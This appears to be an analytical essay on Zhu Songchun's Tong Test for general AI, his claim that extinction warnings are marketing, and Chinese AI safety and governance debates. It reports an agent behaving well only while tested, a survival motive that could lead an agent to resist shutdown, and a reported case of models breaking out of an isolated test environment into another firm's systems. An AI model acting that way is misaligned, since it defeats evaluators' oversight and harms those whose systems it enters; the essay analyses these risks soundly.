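The clearest official step so far is a local Beijing standard, DB11/T 2520-2026, listed in BIGAI's *Latest Updates*. It took effect on 1 September 2026. It covers tests of the visual abilities of general AI in the home, so it corresponds to one of the Tong Test's six scales and leaves out values. The standard is voluntary, as the "T" in its number indicates.

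Other Chinese proposals have gone further internationally than the Tong Test. SESEC describes an industry standard for testing embodied intelligence that has also become a project at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. ITU also lists a proposed method for evaluating agents based on large pre-trained models, the approach Zhu rejects. China's industry ministry, China Telecom and an institute in Nanjing support that proposal. Neither description mentions the Tong Test.

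### How it differs from current safety evaluations

Yuan's January 2025 article says the Tong Test offers "proactive solutions" to problems of AI safety and governance. The phrase comes from Yuan's summary of the interview, and the article does not explain it. One possible meaning comes from BIGAI's brochure, which describes a Beijing laboratory for AI safety and standards that plans to combine ethical tests, graded safety levels and legislation. A regulator could, for example, require an agent to reach a certain value level before it leaves the simulator, which would give Zhu a criterion for opening the cage he described to Stuart Russell.

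Current safety evaluations start from possible harms. Testers ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system, whether it deceives its users, and whether people can get around its safeguards. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* mentions joint tests by Japan and the United Kingdom of whether safeguards hold up in languages other than English. The Beijing laboratory does similar work. In a 2024 cyber-defence exercise run by the Ministry of Public Security, it used a platform that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses.

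A high ability level counts as success in the Tong Test, whereas a high hacking score in a test for dangerous capabilities is a reason to add safeguards. An agent could reach level 5 on every ability scale but only level 1 on values, the combination safety researchers would fear most. The six scores would show this, but Peng and colleagues set no minimum value level for highly capable agents. Another problem is that the lowest value level concerns survival. If that includes the agent's own survival, an agent would earn credit for a motive that could lead it to resist being switched off.

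The Tong Test can, however, detect failures that a search for dangerous behaviour would miss, such as an agent ignoring a crying baby. Few people would want such an agent in their home, even though it has not attacked anyone or broken a rule.

### Grading values that an agent may hide

The Tong Test has the same weakness as Zhu's cage, because an agent that recognises a test could behave well until it ends. Peng and colleagues require new scenes for every test, which prevents the agent from memorising answers, and suggest adding human participants. But the agent could still recognise a new simulated room as a simulation. In Zhang and colleagues' evaluation, the prompt even told the model that it would have to complete a series of tasks.

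Peng and colleagues allow an agent's values to be explicit, implicit or mixed, so testers cannot always read the value function. When the values are implicit, testers must watch the agent's behaviour instead.

Their better reply is that safety should not depend on the grade alone. They call for systems independent of the agent to constrain the tasks it generates and its actions. This concedes that even an agent with a high value level would need outside controls, which is significant for a group that puts values at the centre of safety.

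### A developer that sets its own standard

BIGAI defines general intelligence, designs the test, maintains the simulator and builds TongTong. Its definition favours its own approach, because it requires the self-generated tasks and internal values that BIGAI says TongTong has and language models lack. The institute can fairly reply that a new kind of agent needs a new kind of test, that the people who build such agents know most about them, and that other AI developers also evaluate their own systems. But a developer's test becomes more credible as a public standard when someone else controls it. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia reports that Singapore's AI testing standard builds on tools from a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority.

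In July 2026 Zhu called for open, systematic testing standards. The open-source simulator fits that aim, but the value test relies on what BIGAI calls an "in-house value dataset", which outsiders would need to examine to judge whose values the test rewards. Also, two laboratories that generate their own fresh scenes will not run quite the same test. They could share the scene generator and its settings but keep the chosen scenes secret until the test begins. An independent laboratory could then compare TongTong, current language models and five-year-old children on the same tasks.

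## What Zhu says about catastrophe, the AGI race and cooperation between countries

In March 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Zhu proposed to the CPPCC's annual session that China treat AGI as a national mission on the level of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that gave the country its nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, a translated round-up of that year's proposals, quotes him as saying that AGI will be the strategic high ground of international competition for the next ten to twenty years. He equated its influence with that of an "atomic bomb" in information technology.

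Zhu's comparison of AGI to atomic bombs is about strategic advantage. He expected AGI to disrupt military affairs, industry, social governance and "cognitive confrontation", and he said that the first country to build a truly general agent would hold an "ace in the hole". He warned that the American lead might widen and asked for domestically controlled clusters of research, industry and investment funds. He did not extend the comparison to the danger that atomic bombs pose to the countries that own them.

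ChinaTalk's summary of the proposal includes no safety measures, though it may have left some out. Other delegates raised safety concerns that month. Kou Gang, a professor of big data and CPPCC member, asked for ethical norms, legal red lines and platforms to monitor AI content. Qi Xiangdong, who runs a cybersecurity firm, warned that ChatGPT could turn people who cannot write code into hackers.

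### Control of the narrative

By January 2025 Zhu was arguing that China should stop measuring itself by American standards. He told Yuan that the contest over general AI is also a struggle for global confidence and for "control of the narrative". In his account, the American-led story is that no other country can overcome the barriers of data, computing power and chips. Companies elsewhere believe it, so they invest cautiously and innovate slowly. International capital flows to the United States and pays for more research there, so a gap that was partly a matter of belief becomes real.

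His remedy is "independence of thought". He says China should follow the principle of "you do you, and I'll do me" and consider the whole board, as in Go. He criticised the "Battle of the Hundred Models" of 2023, in which Chinese companies rushed out imitations of ChatGPT, as a waste of resources.

Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which shook financial markets around the world (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). DeepSeek's success supported part of Zhu's argument by showing that a Chinese company could compete despite the supposed barriers. But the confidence he wanted came from a large language model, the kind of system he had told China not to rely on.

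In a March 2026 conversation with the broadcaster CGTN, which Geopolitechs transcribed, Zhu said most people in companies who talk about AGI have not done deep research on it. He called them entrepreneurs who use the term to raise funds and attract attention. He also described TongTong as "really the first AGI agent".

Zhu has his own interest here. He leads an institute devoted to AGI, and in 2023 he asked the state for support, arguing that AGI would decide the competition between countries. He also cited the public's feeling, since ChatGPT, that AGI was within reach. Both Zhu and the entrepreneurs may have a motive to exaggerate, but that doesn't make their claims false, and the claims still have to be checked on their merits.

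### Extinction warnings as a sales technique

Zhu, the director of BIGAI, gave his fullest statement on catastrophic risk on 19 July 2026, in a speech at the "Thinkers' Forum" of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The text of the speech opens with a history of AI enthusiasm under three headings: narratives, marketing and bubbles. In an interview published two days after the speech, Zhu urged China's AI industry not to let "Musk faith" lead it astray. He had last appeared at the conference in 2019, according to the interview's introduction.

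Zhu says that after 2016 "America First" replaced globalisation as the dominant story in American politics, and the United States chose AGI as the strategic anchor it needed against a rising China. In his account, Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington then worked together, drawing the world's capital into American data centres, power grids and chip plants. He thinks Washington tolerates the resulting bubble because these assets, and the talent that gathers around them, will remain in America after it bursts. He cites the dot-com crash as a precedent, because it left behind the fibre-optic networks and engineers that supported two decades of American dominance in technology.

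As further evidence of a national strategy, he says that in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced systems. DigiChina's *Forum* notes that American laboratories had also been stressing the risks of China's rise in AI before the Shanghai conference.

Zhu adds that the recent turmoil in technology shares confirms the doubts he raised about large models in January 2025. But a fall in share prices is poor evidence about what the technology can do. In the precedent Zhu himself uses, internet companies were overpriced in 1999 and the internet still transformed the economy.

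He then names three misjudgements that he says companies have packaged to attract investment. One equates large language models with AGI. Another is the "scaling law", the belief that AGI will emerge if developers keep adding data, parameters and computing power. The last is what he calls the "human crisis narrative", the idea that AI may exterminate humanity. He mentions the summits on the subject in Britain, San Francisco, Seoul and Paris, the new research institutes, and the scientists who called for a pause in developing large models. He considers such alarm "to a considerable degree" part of the marketing strategy of some AI start-ups. In his view, companies attract more capital when they make their technology sound more powerful and dangerous.

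Zhu's example is Anthropic, which said that its Mythos 5 model was too capable and too risky for general release. He says the company used the resulting scarcity to attract investors before listing its shares, and that people in the industry call this "Oppenheimer-style marketing". He adds that this does not mean AI safety and regulation are unimportant, only that the logic of capital lies behind the exaggeration of the problem into human extinction.

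But a company can also profit from a true warning. If Mythos 5 really was too risky for general release, withholding it would have created the same scarcity and attracted the same investors. So only tests of the model, not the company's commercial motive, could show whether the warning was honest.

A milder version of his argument, which does not depend on claims about sales tactics, appears in an essay published by Tsinghua CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security. The essay points out that nobody can show conclusively whether the greatest risk from AI is mass unemployment, discrimination, a takeover by superintelligence or something else, so countries can emphasise the risks that suit them. Talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents American companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. This explains why these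 terms appeal to the US government but leaves open how large the risk is.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Zhu's critics and admirers could both take the July speech to mean that he thinks advanced AI is harmless. He does not say so. He makes two other claims:

- **Language models are not AGI.** Zhu says this outright. He describes them as tools for matching statistical patterns in sequences of words, without real understanding, reasoning or knowledge of causes.
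- **Talk of imminent AGI serves fundraising and American strategy.** He says this too, in both the CGTN conversation and the speech.

Neither of these supports the claim that advanced AI is not dangerous, and Zhu's qualification about safety and regulation suggests the opposite. He does reject the scale of the warnings, calling extinction an exaggeration. In that passage he explains why companies would want to exaggerate, but gives no reason to think that extinction could not happen.

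A sceptic about language models might not worry about losing control of a pattern-matching tool, but Zhu's research programme aims to build something else, which makes the question of control harder to dismiss. In his *People's Daily* essay, he expects large numbers of agents with "autonomous consciousness" and their own value judgements to enter human society. He asks how carbon-based civilisation and silicon-based agents can live together, and calls this a question for civilisation as well as for technology. He presents coexistence as something people must work out, which implies that it could go wrong.

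Zhu is also one of about two dozen co-authors of *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), which was led by researchers at Peking University and covers AI systems that seek power or deceive their overseers. Its first version cites the Center for AI Safety's statement, issued that year, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Co-authorship shows that Zhu was willing to be associated with research on these risks, but not which parts he wrote or whether he accepts every position the survey reports. His 2026 speech is better evidence of what he thinks about extinction, because in it he speaks for himself.

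Zhu has also discussed alignment in public with people who take the risk of catastrophe seriously. SafeAI's *Distinctive Voices* announced a panel with him and Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

### Chinese scientists who share the alarm

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects a good number of extinction warnings from Chinese academics, which one would not expect if such warnings came mainly from American start-ups. MIRI is an American organisation that has long warned of human extinction from AI, so it had reason to look for allies, but the statements are on record.

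The clearest warnings come from Yi Zeng, an AI researcher who told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He said people have not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. Zeng signed that year's open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. MIRI's three-page selection does not mention Zhu, but that is little evidence about whether he signed either one.

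Yet Zeng's remedy resembles Zhu's. According to China News Service, Zeng told a Beijing forum in July 2026 that language models reflect the statistics of internet text and have not formed human values of their own. He proposed giving them a cognitive architecture for self-perception, perspective-taking and empathy, so that they could develop moral judgement from within, alongside outside governance. His team has catalogued 176 types of negative human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current models. Zhu could find that reassuring, but Zeng concluded that many risks have yet to surface. Both men think safe machines need inner values, so Zhu's view of extinction does not follow from his approach to building such machines.

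Huang Tiejun's institutional role is closer to Zhu's. He also teaches at Peking University, and he chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory separate from BIGAI that was among the first in China to develop large language models. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces his interest in machines that surpass people to 2015. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on countermeasures against the security risks of AGI, and in 2023 he signed the pause letter. Because the letter asked developers to stop, signing it is hard to explain as marketing for one's own models.

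But signatures are also limited evidence of what people do. Huang later said that the right response to risk is to build stronger shields, not blunt the spear, and Logogram observes that his academy has produced little safety research. An institute whose director mocks extinction talk could do more for safety than one whose director signed a letter. Comparing them would have to involve looking at their research, their tests and the limits they place on their own systems.

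Chinese safety institutions do not depend on Zhu. In February 2025 a group of scientists and policy experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents the country in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues trace it to a small group of Chinese scientists who grew concerned in the late 2010s. They name three members that already test models for risks: Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and an academy under the industry ministry. BIGAI is not one of the three. Zhu has pursued the subject through his own organizations, and writes in *People's Daily* that since 2020 he has helped set up a research platform or project on AI safety and governance.

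The Chinese leadership also takes a different tone from Zhu. Xi Jinping opened the same Shanghai conference on 17 July, two days before Zhu spoke, with a call to "forestall loss of control" and to keep AI under human control at all times. The two speeches do not contradict each other, because losing control of AI need not mean extinction. But Xi treated the danger as one for governments to address, while Zhu, in discussing extinction, traced it largely to the interests of investors.

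### Harm from systems that Zhu does not count as AGI

Even if Zhu's first claim is right, it offers little protection. Agents built on language models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, each solving five of the six with written proofs. Zhu can still deny that such systems are general in his sense, but his statement that language models lack real reasoning is much harder to reconcile with proofs of newly set problems. If pattern matching can produce such proofs, describing language models as pattern matchers no longer identifies a limit on what they can do.

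The same abilities can cause damage. In July 2026 China News Service reported that OpenAI had admitted losing control of two of its models during an internal evaluation. The report said the models broke out of an isolated test environment and into another company's systems. By Zhu's definition neither model was AGI, and in his view neither had motives. But a system without motives can still do this kind of harm if it has a task and can pursue it in ways its developers failed to rule out.

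Zhang Bo, one of the founders of Chinese AI research, made the point in a 2022 speech, before ChatGPT existed. Logogram quotes him recalling that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence. Instead, he said, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary." Zhang was thinking mainly of deepfakes, fraud and unreliable neural networks, and machines have since become far more capable. A government that waited for AGI in Zhu's sense before regulating would have had no rules for the OpenAI incident.

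Accountability is also a problem. Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China, told the July forum that because generative AI is opaque and agents can act, safety failures at work become routine and it is less clear who is responsible for them. Zhu accepts regulation, which leaves room for rules on such systems. The explicit architecture he argues for is also meant to make AI more reliable, since engineers could in principle trace a bad decision to the part that produced it. But companies are deploying language models now, and people need a way to control them whether or not a better kind of agent arrives.

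### Cooperation between countries that want to rely on themselves

Zhu sets out his ideas on international cooperation in the *People's Daily* essay. Countries disagree about who should lead in writing rules for AI, how to supervise it, whose values it should embody and which methods to use. Zhu reduces all four disputes to the problem of coordinating different value systems. He accuses some countries of trying to monopolise technical standards through unilateral rules, which splits the world into those who make the rules and those who have to accept them.

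He wants developers to build respect for each country's digital sovereignty and local values into the basic architecture of AI. He also wants global governance to represent the technical needs of developing countries. He says researchers should work together across borders, and better-equipped countries should help others develop and govern AI in ways that suit local conditions. He calls this "technological empowerment" and contrasts it with "technological colonisation".

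This is compatible with his call for self-reliance, because China can stop depending on foreign technology and ideas and still share its own. But a government that adopts an architecture from Beijing may come to depend on China as others have depended on American models, and Zhu's own story about Anthropic shows what a supplier's government can do. Partners would be self-reliant in his sense only if they could run, inspect and change the system without Chinese permission.

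Giving agents local values also helps with some problems more than others. Two countries could use the same household agent and give it different rules about privacy or respect for the elderly. But if one country's values permitted an agent to break into computers abroad, respecting those values would protect the attacking country instead of its victims. Countries need common limits for such cases, and those limits would have to bind rivals who do not trust one another.

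Zhu's recommendations in the essay concern fair access and representation. They do not include shared red lines, inspections or a duty to report accidents. Xi's speech in July went further on safety, calling for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Early warning across borders would require China and the United States to tell each other about failures that each might prefer to hide, which is awkward for anyone who regards AGI as a strategic advantage.

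Zhu and his team at Peking University's Wuhan AI institute have built a large social simulator in which many agents interact. He says their research with it shows that Eastern and Western civilisations are outcomes of one model under different conditions. This idea offers rivals a common language, because people could ask which conditions produce which pattern instead of arguing about who is right. He hopes this will dispel the myth that one civilisation is superior.

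An American negotiator would have reason to hesitate. The people who build a simulator choose its variables, and Zhu says that one purpose of this one is to verify China's historical experience of "unity in diversity", so he has stated the expected finding before the experiment. He also writes that competition over AGI is ultimately competition between cultures, because rivals can catch up in technology and copy models, while the values a civilisation gives its agents decide their long-term course. If countries compete over values, each has a reason to resist a common standard for them.
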